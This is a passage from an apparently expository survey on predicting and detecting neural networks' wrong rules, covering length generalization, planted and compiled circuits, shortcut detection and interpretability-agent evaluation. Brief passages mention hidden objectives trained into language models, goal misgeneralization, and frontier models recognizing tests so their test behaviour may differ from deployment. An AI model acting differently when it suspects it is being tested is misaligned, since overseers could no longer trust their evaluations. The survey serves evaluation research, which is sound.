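Longer strings cause the same problem. A string of 128 symbols has 64 ones on average, but a training string has at most 40. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length. Random position shifts helped but did not restore perfect accuracy. The parity transformers whose failures were missed by automaton extraction may have had the same weakness.

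All this is behavioural evidence. Liu and colleagues did not locate the count inside these networks, and they present counting as a possible explanation.

They did train a transformer that follows the automaton step by step. It wrote down the state after every symbol, and a built-in bias directed its attention towards recent positions. This transformer stayed perfectly accurate on sequences with unfamiliar lengths and shares of 1s. Writing down the states without the bias did not improve length generalization, probably because a model can still count as before without using the states it has written. The step-by-step method takes one step per symbol, so it is slower than a shortcut.

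### One bit of memory

The flip-flop task described earlier isolates the other basic part of an automaton, a memory that a symbol can overwrite. In the string `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0`, the letters stand for write, ignore and read, so the last bit must repeat the 0 written after `w`. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can solve the task. The first layer marks the bit after each `w`, and the second attends to the latest marked bit.

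They trained networks on strings of 512 symbols, which contain 256 instructions, and tested them on two distributions in which kinds of string that were rare in training are common.

| Strings | Share of "ignore" instructions | Average number of writes | Reads in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 80% | 26 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 345,781 |

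Every valid string has some probability in training, so the sparse and dense tests only change how often each kind of string appears. For a read late in the string, the chance that none of the previous 100 instructions was a write rises from about 1 in 38,000 in training to 37% on the sparse test.

The main transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters, and the researchers trained it 500 times. Most runs produced the sporadic errors described earlier, although most of their answers were right even on sparse strings. The LSTMs that made no such errors had only 133,000 parameters and trained for a twentieth as many steps. The transformers' error-free result on familiar strings is weak evidence because, by the earlier rule of thumb, 26,508 independent reads without an error rule out only error rates above about 1 in 9,000.

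The researchers trained more than 10,000 transformers to look for a fix. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by far, and in six of 25 such runs they found no errors. More data of the original kind, longer training and larger networks helped much less, and changes that reduced errors on sparse strings often increased them on dense ones. Strong dropout, which randomly switched off half of the values that represent each symbol during training, reduced errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. A penalty on widely spread attention reduced errors about tenfold. No setting reliably removed the errors without sparse and dense strings in the training data.

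Several mechanisms could contribute. A network that looked only at the last few symbols would fail on sparse strings, but this cannot explain errors on dense strings, where the latest write is close by. Another candidate is dilution. If all of a head's attention scores lie between −σ and σ, the largest share of attention it can give to one of T positions is

e^(2σ) / (e^(2σ) + T − 1).

With σ = 3, a single position can receive at most 80% of the attention when there are 100 positions and 44% when there are 512. The rest goes to other positions, which may hold the wrong bit. This dilution causes no errors if those positions contribute nothing to the output.

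Sharply focused attention can fail on long strings for a different reason. In a simplified one-layer model, the score that position i gives to position j includes a term c × i × j. If c is positive and the only write is at the start of the string, later positions outscore that write once the string is long enough. If c is negative, an early write eventually outscores a recent one. Only c = 0 works at every length, and training is unlikely to make c exactly zero.

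Attention patterns explained some errors in the smallest models, which had one layer and one head and learned to concentrate their attention. One attended strongly to the first write when it should have used a later one. Another attended to the correct write early in a string of more than 800 symbols, but its attention drifted to recent, irrelevant symbols towards the end.

Attention was much less informative in the six-layer models. One head in a model with sharpened attention showed exactly the ideal pattern, but such models still made errors. Without sharpening, a model could give an incorrect symbol the most attention and still answer correctly, because its output also depends on the vectors that symbols contribute, as in the bracket models of Wen and colleagues.

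### Adding one to a binary number

In the flip-flop study, the researchers chose unusual distributions and then looked for causes of failure. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) instead tried to predict from a network's algorithm which inputs it would fail on.

A recursive procedure solves a problem by applying itself to a smaller part of that problem. For example, a recursive procedure can add one to a binary number. If the last digit is 0, the procedure changes it to 1. If the last digit is 1, the procedure changes it to 0 and adds one to the number formed by the digits before it. The procedure turns `1011` into `1100`, and it repeats once for each 1 at the end of the number.

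Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on pairs of numbers such as these, with one part reading the input and another writing the answer digit by digit. Attention patterns suggested that a head in the last layer had a special role in the repeated part of the calculation. To test this, they interfered with the model as it wrote. When they corrupted digits it had already written, it could still write the rest correctly, so it relied mainly on position. When they moved the position signal that precedes the final run of changes, the model started writing a 1 followed by 0s at the new place.

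From these experiments they reconstructed the following procedure:

1. Use the input to find where the final run of 1s begins and how long the answer should be.
2. Copy the digits before the last 0.
3. Write a single 1 in place of that 0.
4. Write 0s until the end.

On `1011`, this copies the first 1, writes another 1 and adds two 0s. The procedure gives correct answers without recursion, but it needs a 0 to replace. The number `111` has none, and its successor `1000` is one digit longer. The position the model looks for then falls in the padding before the number. The model writes the leading 1 but stops one digit early, which gives `100`.

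Zhang and colleagues say that their reconstruction correctly predicts 91% of failures. They calculated this figure from the errors of a model trained with a relatively high learning rate. In 91% of its wrong answers, the model wrote one 0 too few, which they attribute to the flaw in its procedure. The figure is therefore the share of observed failures that the flaw explains, rather than the success rate of forecasts made in advance.

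A better test of the reconstruction is whether it predicts which inputs the model gets wrong. It implies that the model should fail on numbers made entirely of 1s, and the model failed on all of them. Random testing would probably miss this, since only one of the 65,536 binary numbers with 17 digits consists entirely of 1s. But an evaluator who grouped the results by recursion depth would have found the failures without looking inside the model, because they occur at the greatest depth possible for each length.

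The reconstruction also does not necessarily hold for other models. With a low learning rate, the special head disappeared and the model followed the procedure less consistently on longer numbers. Models that received the digits in reverse order instead learned to write 0s up to the first 1 in the answer and then copy the remaining digits. When the researchers inserted a 1 too early, the model switched to copying and reproduced the remaining digits perfectly in about 93% of cases.

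The second task was to list the labels in a binary tree. In a tree with `a` at the top, `c` on the left and `t` on the right, a preorder traversal lists the top first (`a c t`), while an inorder traversal lists the left branch first (`c a t`). The models could do preorder traversals of unfamiliar trees but failed completely on inorder ones. The written form of a tree already has its labels in preorder, so a model only needs to copy them and skip the brackets. This shortcut gives the correct preorder traversal for every tree, so there is no misgeneralization to detect.

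Splitting an inorder traversal into smaller steps made it easier to learn, but models then learned shortcuts that worked only at certain depths. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024) found that transformers with one or two layers could perform single steps of the binary task perfectly. Combining the steps therefore seems to be harder than learning each one.

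### Failures inside the training distribution

Reading a network's weights can also expose failures on strings from its training distribution. In one small experiment, transformers learned to predict the next letter in strings made of a random six-letter block repeated four times. They had one or two layers and no feedforward parts, and the one-layer version had a modification that helped it copy.

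The weights linking the current letter directly to the prediction made the networks less likely to repeat that letter. This usually does little harm, since a random letter follows itself only once in 26 times. But it suggests that the networks should struggle with blocks such as `AABBCC`, and they did. The average loss on such strings was 2.31 for both networks, compared with 1.24 for the one-layer network and 1.40 for the two-layer network on ordinary strings. Only one random block in 17,576 consists of three doubled letters, so these failures have almost no effect on an average score.

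The weights and attention patterns also suggested how the networks would differ on unfamiliar strings. The one-layer network mainly copied from the previous six letters, while the two-layer network seemed to look for the earliest matching text. After `XYZRSTABCDEF`, the one-layer network should therefore continue with `ABCDEF` and the two-layer network with `XYZRST`. Both networks had a lower loss on the predicted continuation than on the alternative, but the difference was much larger for the two-layer network (0.73 against 6.42) than for the one-layer network (0.73 against 0.99).

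### What an evaluator must know beforehand

A stress test needs only the network's answers, but its designers must have a good idea of what to vary. This was easy in the flip-flop task because the researchers had written the program that generates the strings and could directly change the share of "ignore" instructions. Even a very large test can miss errors that depend on a property nobody thinks to vary.

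Reconstructing an algorithm requires access to the model's internals and considerable work on each model, but the evaluator doesn't have to guess which inputs are difficult. For example, examining the weights revealed a reason to test doubled letters, which would otherwise be an odd choice. The evaluator still needs to know the intended rule to recognize that a step in the algorithm is wrong. The reconstruction must also be accurate, which can only be checked by running the network on inputs for which the reconstruction gives a definite prediction.

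The parity experiment combined the two. A mathematical construction showed that a transformer could compute parity by counting, which suggested varying the number of 1s. The researchers needed a plausible idea of the trained network's algorithm, but they did not have to reverse-engineer the network first.

### Which rules extend to longer strings

A third way to anticipate failures requires only the intended rule and the architecture. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, ask which rules a transformer can learn from short strings and still apply to longer ones. They analyse an idealized learner that works as follows:

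1. For each length n, consider transformers that can process strings of up to n symbols.
2. Keep those that follow the intended rule on every string of up to n/2 symbols.
3. Choose one that is close to the simplest, where extra layers, larger weights and attention between distant positions all count as complexity.

The researchers prove that for certain rules, once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on all strings of length between n/2 and n. These are the rules that a single idealized transformer can follow at every length when the only positional information it uses is a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions, and the distance between nearby symbols.

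To test whether a rule qualifies, researchers try to write it in C-RASP, a small programming language that counts symbols and compares the counts. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls this framework the most predictive account known. It correctly predicts that transformers can extend languages that need only comparisons of counts to longer strings, but cannot do the same for parity. Comparing counts is not enough for parity because the answer changes with every additional 1, however many there are.

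The bracket rule Equal-Count compares two counts at the end of the string. The Nested rule also needs only counts, since a program can compare the bracket counts at each position, count the violations and accept the string if there are none. Both rules should therefore extend to longer strings, and the theory does not predict which one a network will learn from ambiguous data.

The guarantee also depends on the idealized learner, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) makes explicit. Ordinary training does not search for the simplest transformer, though Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights already discourage attention between distant positions. An evaluator also cannot tell from "large enough" whether training on 40 symbols suffices. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) sets up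 a more concrete test of an algebraic theory by training transformers on 125 regular languages at lengths of up to 50 and testing them at lengths of up to 500.

Networks can start failing immediately beyond the training range. *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) trained networks to recognize strings made of a word followed by an exact copy, such as `abbabb`. The training words had up to 11 letters.

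| Length of the word | Transformer accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 (new strings) | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| 12 | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| 13 | 50.2% | 90.4% |

Guessing gives 50%, so one extra letter in the word brought the transformer close to chance. Some of its attention heads lined up the two halves of the string, as a correct method would. An evaluator who saw this pattern on familiar strings would have had no warning that the model would fail on longer ones.

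*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) offers a possible reason for such abrupt failures. It presents evidence that transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each string length, whereas recurrent networks reuse one across lengths. Transformers learned to track states fairly efficiently when all strings had the same length, but needed much more data to cover several lengths. If each length has its own solution, a reconstruction based on strings of 20 symbols may not describe what the network does with strings of 30.

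Recurrence only partly solves the problem. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that recurrence can greatly extend the range of lengths over which a network tracks states, while enlarging a transformer of fixed depth brings no comparable gain. The benefit depends on how the input represents operations and positions, and accuracy still approaches chance on much longer strings.

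## Networks built to contain a chosen rule

Researchers who train a network on a formal language know the intended rule exactly, but they have to infer the network's actual mechanism from its answers and activations. Some mechanisms in the earlier experiments therefore remain uncertain. For example, nobody has established whether the First-Symbol bracket models contain a dormant shortcut or a single rule that combines the first symbol with the counts. With a planted rule, researchers choose the mechanism and build or train it into the network, so they know in advance what a detector should find, although how sure they can be depends on how they planted the rule.

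### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct method is to write the rule as a program and compile it into a transformer's weights, with no training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for short programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. C-RASP, from the previous section, is a variant of RASP. One kind of RASP operation changes the value at each position separately, as a feedforward layer does. The other selects some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

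One of their programs computes the fraction of symbols so far that are `x`. It marks each `x` with 1 and every other symbol with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. For `xacx`, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. With `(` in place of `x`, the same program would be almost enough to check the bracket rules. Equal-Count requires the last fraction to be 1/2, and Nested also requires every fraction to be at least 1/2. Lindner and colleagues also compiled a checker for correctly nested brackets.

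The compiler works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation into an attention block or a feedforward block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own directions in the network's internal vectors.
6. Write out the weights.

The compiled network for the fraction program has internal vectors with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction.

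Trained networks are much less tidy than compiled ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and that its variables never share directions, as they often seem to in trained networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which still uses compiled models as test cases, adds that these models have only hard attention, in which a head ignores every position it does not select. A detector that reads variables off the axes of the activation space could do perfectly on compiled networks and fail on trained ones.

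Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions. The fraction network worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, whereas the compressed network apparently stored the position as a single quantity. The mechanism changed even though the training penalized differences in the layer outputs, so the program was no longer an exact description of how the network worked. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for an interpretability method.

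### Training a network around a known circuit

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to contain known circuits. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a computation. For 85 of the models, the circuit comes from a compiled program. The remaining model uses a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving something away, this circuit predicts "Mary" as the recipient.

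The training method relies on interchange interventions. The researchers run the network on one input but replace the activations of one component with those it has on a second input. Training then imposes three penalties:

- **Behaviour.** Without any intervention, the network must give the right answer.
- **Circuit components.** After an exchange in a component that stands for part of the program, the output must match the program's output after the same exchange.
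- **Other components.** An exchange anywhere else must leave the answer unchanged.

An earlier version of the method lacked the third penalty. Networks trained that way could pass every check on their circuit components even though other components also influenced the answer. Gupta and colleagues used all three penalties and trained each of their 16 main models until it passed every check on the validation data.

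Those checks cover only inputs from the task's own distribution, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that components outside the circuit may start to matter on other inputs. This seriously limits the use of planted networks for testing misgeneralization detectors, because a planted network could follow an unplanned rule on the unfamiliar strings that the test concerns. A compiled network avoids this problem because its weights implement the program for every input up to its maximum length.

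Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare five methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a true connection above a false one.

- ACDC tests connections by intervening on them and keeps those that affect the output. It was among the best methods.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches components off, much like the pruning of the question-formation models. A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score from this method about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). A version that masks connections came closer but was still significantly worse than ACDC.
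- Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. The basic version did poorly. A version that combines gradients from several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. Testing on planted circuits therefore revealed a difference between the two methods, but the planting may have contributed to it. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every check was perfect, and this would handicap methods that rely on gradients.

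When the researchers set activations to zero instead of exchanging or averaging them, components outside the circuit unexpectedly affected the output. The planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, or zeroing may simply be an unreliable test, as many researchers believe.

In other respects the models resemble ordinary ones. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those of a normally trained network. The researchers argue that a method that fails on such small models will not give faithful results on large ones. That inference is sound only if the failure doesn't come from a peculiarity of these models, such as their small gradients.

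Finding a circuit is also only part of detecting a wrong rule. A method could identify every connection in a bracket classifier without showing whether those connections count brackets or check their nesting. The InterpBench models were trained to compute their intended functions correctly, so the benchmark includes no model that was deliberately given a nearly correct rule instead.

### Planting a shortcut in the data

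A third approach trains the weights in the ordinary way and plants a near-miss rule in the data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with transformers that evaluate expressions such as `add(square(double(2)),1)`, where integer results keep only their last digit. The task is arithmetic rather than formal-language recognition, but the paper illustrates its theory with a formal language. A learner trained on every binary string of up to four symbols can fit the language 0ⁿ1ⁿ by accepting only `01` and `0011`, but it will then reject every longer string.

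The transformers write out their working. The chain-of-thought model keeps all the working so far in its context, while the recursive model opens a fresh context for each sub-expression and passes back only the result. Both were nearly perfect when the working was no longer than in training. When it was 25% to 50% longer, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the recursive model still scored 99.3%.

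Errors like these do not reveal what the chain-of-thought model had learned instead. Yang and colleagues therefore planted a signal S that agreed with the answer throughout training. The signal was visible in the full working but hidden from the recursive model. At test time they broke the link between S and the answer, and measured

shortcut rate = (test expressions on which the model answers S) / (all test expressions).

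The first construction uses the expression `add(square(square(Z)),Y)`, where `Z` is a long sub-expression with value z and all arithmetic is mod 10. In training, Y is always z − z⁴ mod 10, so the answer is always z, and the model can copy it from its earlier working. For example, if z is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which is 1 mod 10, and Y is 2, so the answer is 3. If Y is 7 at test time, the correct answer is 8, but copying still gives 3.

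The other five signals are a number from an intermediate step whose result the program discards, the sum of the first three intermediate results in `Z`, the sum of the last three, the sum of the positions at which an intermediate result is 0, and whether the final answer is at an odd or even position in the working. Sums again keep only their last digit. Yang and colleagues tested each model on 300 expressions with the link intact and 300 with it broken.

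| Planted signal | Chain-of-thought accuracy, link intact | Chain-of-thought accuracy, link broken | Shortcut rate | Recursive accuracy, link broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied value | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Discarded number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| First three results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Last three results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Positions of zeros | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
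| Odd or even position | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

Where the answer is a digit, a model that ignored S would match S's answer only about one time in ten, so even 69.7% is strong evidence that the model used the shortcut. The last row has only two possible answers, and its test contains only expressions for which S is wrong. Every error therefore counts as following the shortcut, and guessing would give a rate of 50%.

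The metric also covers only the shortcut the experimenters thought of. In the row for the last three results, at least 19% of the answers were neither correct nor equal to S, so something else must explain those errors.

Squaring z twice gives a last digit of 1 for z = 1, 3, 7 and 9, which prevents the recursive model from working out z from its own context and learning the same shortcut. If every z gave a different last digit, the model could do this. Yang and colleagues excluded constructions that leaked the signal in this way, and some in which the recursive model's context did not determine the intended rule.

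Planting a shortcut this way makes it available but does not guarantee that the network will use it. We check that afterwards with the shortcut rate, measured on expressions where S and the correct answer differ. Because this requires knowing S, we can use the rate to label networks for testing a detector, but it is not a blind detector itself.

One of the paper's theorems suggests a test that requires no list of shortcuts. Suppose a learner fits the training data with a rule over the full working that is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the relevant context. Then the learner answers at least one training example correctly when it sees the full working but wrongly when it sees only the relevant part. An evaluator could remove the supposedly irrelevant text and check whether the answers change. The evaluator would still have to know which text is irrelevant, and some shortcuts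 do not meet the theorem's condition.

### Certifying which candidate is right

Testing a network on separating inputs does not show what it does on untested inputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that determines this for a limited set of inputs. The networks in the paper classify images, but the ambiguity has the same form as the one between counting and nesting in formal languages.

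Each image shows three handwritten digits in coloured ink. The first is a pointer. If it is below 5, it selects the second digit, and otherwise the third. The label indicates whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the simpler of two versions, every large digit in the observed images is red and every small one is green, so a network could use colour instead of shape. Ordinary image classifiers trained on up to 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out ones, but their outputs did not match the intended rule on about half of the images in which the researchers had changed one digit's size or colour.

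The audited networks pass each digit through a single unit that is either on or off. On unfamiliar images, that unit might respond to shape, to colour, only to both together, or to either. With three digits, this gives 4³ = 64 candidate descriptions, which all fit the observed images. The procedure, Interventional Separation Selection, then works as follows:

1. Find the cheapest intervention on which two remaining candidates predict different answers. Changing one digit's colour or size costs 1.
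2. Apply it to the network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong answer.
3. Repeat until no intervention with a cost of at most R separates the remaining candidates.

If the true description was among the initial candidates, every remaining candidate now agrees with the network on all permitted interventions up to cost R, including those that nobody ran. This guarantee involves no probability, and anyone can check the stopping condition without knowing the true description. For R = 2, the procedure never needed more than six interventions on the image. No method can guarantee fewer, since each intervention has two possible answers and there are 64 = 2⁶ possibilities to distinguish. The procedure changed 8.6 variables on average, compared with 25.9 for randomly chosen interventions with the same stopping condition.

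Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the certificates by running every permitted intervention. All 53,496 runs in which the true description was a candidate ended with a correct certificate. In the second version, the ink can have any hue between green and red, and the certificate allows an error of 0.05 in the output probability. Certifying hue changes of up to half the range took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

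The guarantee fails if the list of candidates omits the correct one. To show this, the researchers built ten "bypass" networks in the simpler version. They trained the pointer's unit to indicate the digit's size, which it did correctly for 99.0% of digits in the wrong colour. However, the output gets the pointer from a second component that responds to colour, not from this unit. A probe on the unit would therefore support the intended rule even though the network follows a different one.

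Interventions on the image still correctly showed that the pointer's colour controls the answer. Interventions inside the network did not help. Every candidate predicts that switching the pointer's unit changes which digit the network selects, and because the predictions are the same, the procedure never tries that switch. All the resulting certificates for R = 2 were void.

In a separate validation phase, the researchers applied 20 random interventions and compared the answers with the survivors' predictions. This exposed 93% of the void certificates, and 69% in the continuous version. By the 3/p rule for random testing, 20 interventions give a 95% chance of catching a wrong description only if it fails on about 15% or more of the permitted interventions.

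In the bracket models, for example, suppose the only candidates are Equal-Count and Nested, but the network follows First-Symbol. The network rejects `)(`, which eliminates Equal-Count. The procedure then certifies Nested because it is the only candidate left, even though the network also accepts `())(`, which is not nested. Testing a few random strings with equal counts would expose the mistake.

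### What a claim about mechanism costs

Listing all the candidates is impossible for most networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how many interventions it takes to establish one particular claim about a network, with a fixed risk of error.

In one of their test cases, a formal-language task, they trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each to compute the parity of binary strings, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which units carry the parity, they fed a network three symbols, replaced the values of some units with the values those units take after a different three symbols, and then fed it three more. Suppose the network receives `101`, has some values replaced with those from `100`, and then receives `010`. The full string `101010` has an odd number of 1s, but `100010` has an even number. If the network outputs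 "even", the replaced units carried the parity.

There are only 512 combinations of strings and 63 possible sets of units, so the researchers could calculate every success rate exactly. This gives a known answer even though nobody planted a rule in the networks. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 networks and four units in one network. Networks with the same accuracy can therefore use different mechanisms.

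A certificate, in this paper, is a procedure that may assert a claim at any point and has at most a chance α of asserting it if it is false. Its cost depends on the information distance D\*, which measures how strongly each intervention, on average, distinguishes the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. He and colleagues prove that any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs at least

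ln(1/α) / D\*

interventions on average. If D\* is zero, no amount of data is enough, as when an evaluator has only the bracket models' answers on familiar strings.

For the claim that some small set of units succeeds more often than a threshold τ, D\* depends on the success rate μ of the best set:

D\* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ)).

With a threshold of 90% and α = 5%, the minimum is about 180 interventions if the best set succeeds 95% of the time, but about 5,200 if it succeeds 91% of the time. This minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold. In tests on a parity network and on versions of GPT-2, the certificates took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum number of interventions.

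He and colleagues also audited seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of attention heads carries the answer to a simple task, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of these claims, the number of interventions fell within the range they had predicted. Showing that no smaller set carries the answer takes more interventions because it means ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

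The usual method, estimating a success rate from a batch of prompts, is less reliable. In the GPT-2 models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still did so 16% of the time.

These certificates concern where a network holds information when given a certain kind of input, and do not show that it follows the intended rule on other kinds of input. An unusual mechanism is not in itself a sign of misgeneralization, since a parity network with a four-unit circuit may generalize as well as one with a two-unit circuit.

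### Detectors that recognize the planting

A detector developed on networks with planted rules might learn to recognize signs of planting, such as the zeros in compiled weights or the small gradients in InterpBench, instead of the wrong rule. If every wrong rule was planted and every right rule came from normal training, a detector could score perfectly just by distinguishing planted networks from normally trained ones. The same concern applies to hidden objectives that researchers train into large language models.

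The remedy is to use the same procedure to plant the right rule as well. Khanzadeh and colleagues did something close to this in 20 of their networks by choosing at random what each unit would respond to. Some units therefore responded to shape, as intended, and others to colour, and all were trained the same way. The chain-of-thought and recursive models of Yang and colleagues are a weaker comparison, because a detector could tell them apart by the format of their working.

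Identical procedures do not remove every difference. For example, a planted shortcut may be unusually strong. The signals used by Yang and colleagues matched the answer in every training example, whereas many real shortcuts are right only most of the time. A detector that does well on planted rules should therefore also be tested on rules that arose from ambiguous data, as in the 270 bracket models, even though those rules are known less precisely.

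### Scoring interpretability agents

Known mechanisms are especially useful for evaluating interpretability agents, AI systems that design and run their own experiments on a network. Researchers often score such agents by whether they reproduce published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of circuits from six earlier analyses and asked it to explain what each component does. GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched the published ones.

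The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the score:

- The published answers can be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.
- The agent may already know the answer. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in a well-known GPT-2 circuit and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering it.
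- The agent may guess. For another circuit, Claude proposed an algorithm similar to the published one without any data.
- The score ignores how the agent reached its answer. A version that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own did about as well.

The researchers tested whether Claude relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance hardly changed at first but fell substantially once the shuffled share exceeded 70%. Memory alone therefore cannot explain Claude's performance, although it may have helped.

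They also tried a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good explanation should group such heads together. The experts' groupings scored better than random ones on all five tasks tested. The score can show whether heads belong together, but not whether the agent has described their function correctly.

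A newly planted rule provides a complete answer that no model can have memorized. This advantage fades once the networks are public, and InterpBench has been available with its circuits since 2024. An agent could still guess a new rule, because anyone who has read about bracket classifiers will suspect counting. Evaluators can control for this by choosing the planted rule at random and measuring how often the agent names it without access to the network. Only an improvement over that baseline is evidence that the agent detected the rule.

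## Do the results carry over to large language models?

Most of the networks described so far were small and learned one artificial task from scratch. A large language model has billions of parameters, learns from almost every kind of text and is then trained to follow instructions. Researchers have only begun to test whether methods that work on toy networks also work at this scale.

### Reasons to expect transfer

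Most large language models are transformers, with the same kinds of attention heads and feedforward layers as the bracket classifiers. Some weaknesses found in small transformers follow from this design. For example, a head in a large model can also spread its attention to other positions when it has to pick out one among thousands.

Natural-language data also often fit more than one rule. In natural language inference, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Lee and colleagues recount that popular datasets for this task contained shortcuts that let models answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. A model trained on such data could learn a near-miss rule that ignores the other sentence.

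McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, on such a dataset, varying only the random seed. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar examples. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Because there are only two possible answers, a copy that scores 0% is not guessing, and may be following a rule such as "sentences with the same words mean the same thing". BERT is now outdated, but the result resembles that of the 270 bracket transformers and shows that pretraining does not always determine which rule a model learns.

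An ambiguous prompt can have a similar effect. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about expressions such as `x + y - 3`. In each one, the model asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate `6 + 2`, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fit both "ask for every unknown" and "ask at least one question", which differ when an expression has no unknowns. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, so the mistake did not come from ambiguity alone.

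### Reasons for doubt

In the bracket experiments, the researchers knew the main candidate rules and could construct strings that distinguished them. Nobody can list all the rules a language model might have learned from training meant to make it helpful. Li and colleagues also needed many models with known rules to calibrate their predictors. A developer usually wants to check one model, and its earlier versions are too few and too closely related to serve as a comparison group.

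Pretraining can also change which rule is easiest to learn. In the question-formation experiments, the statements a network copied largely determined how it formed questions. Pretraining could have the same effect on a much larger scale, because it exposes a model to so much text that bears indirectly on later tasks. This may make a model more or less likely to learn the intended rule, so the tendency of one-layer transformers to count brackets is a poor guide to what a pretrained model will do.

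Individual heads may matter less in large models. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. Five heads in the first layer together gave a good estimate of the count (R² of 0.93), and 11 heads across the first two layers gave a better one (0.97). No single head's output varied enough to represent the full range of counts. A detector that looks for a single head responsible for a behavior could easily miss a mechanism like this.

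A further difficulty is that learning the wrong rule differs from learning the wrong goal. One example of goal misgeneralization from Shah and colleagues does resemble a failure on longer strings. In a simple game, an agent earns points for apples, loses them when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. Longer tests would expose both this agent and a network that fails on long strings, but only the agent keeps using a skill for the wrong purpose.

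Recent frontier models often identify a situation as a possible test, which toy networks cannot do, so a frontier model's behaviour in a test may not show how it behaves in use.

### Predicting errors on changed prompts

The counterfactual simulation method of Huang and colleagues is one of the most direct attempts to predict a language model's errors on unfamiliar inputs. It outperformed other methods in eight of ten tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers changed the prompts for each of five tasks in two ways, such as adding typos or translating part of the text, and deliberately chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives the AUROC for four of the ten tests.

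| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence (best version) | Probe on the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient of an object, with names from another language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
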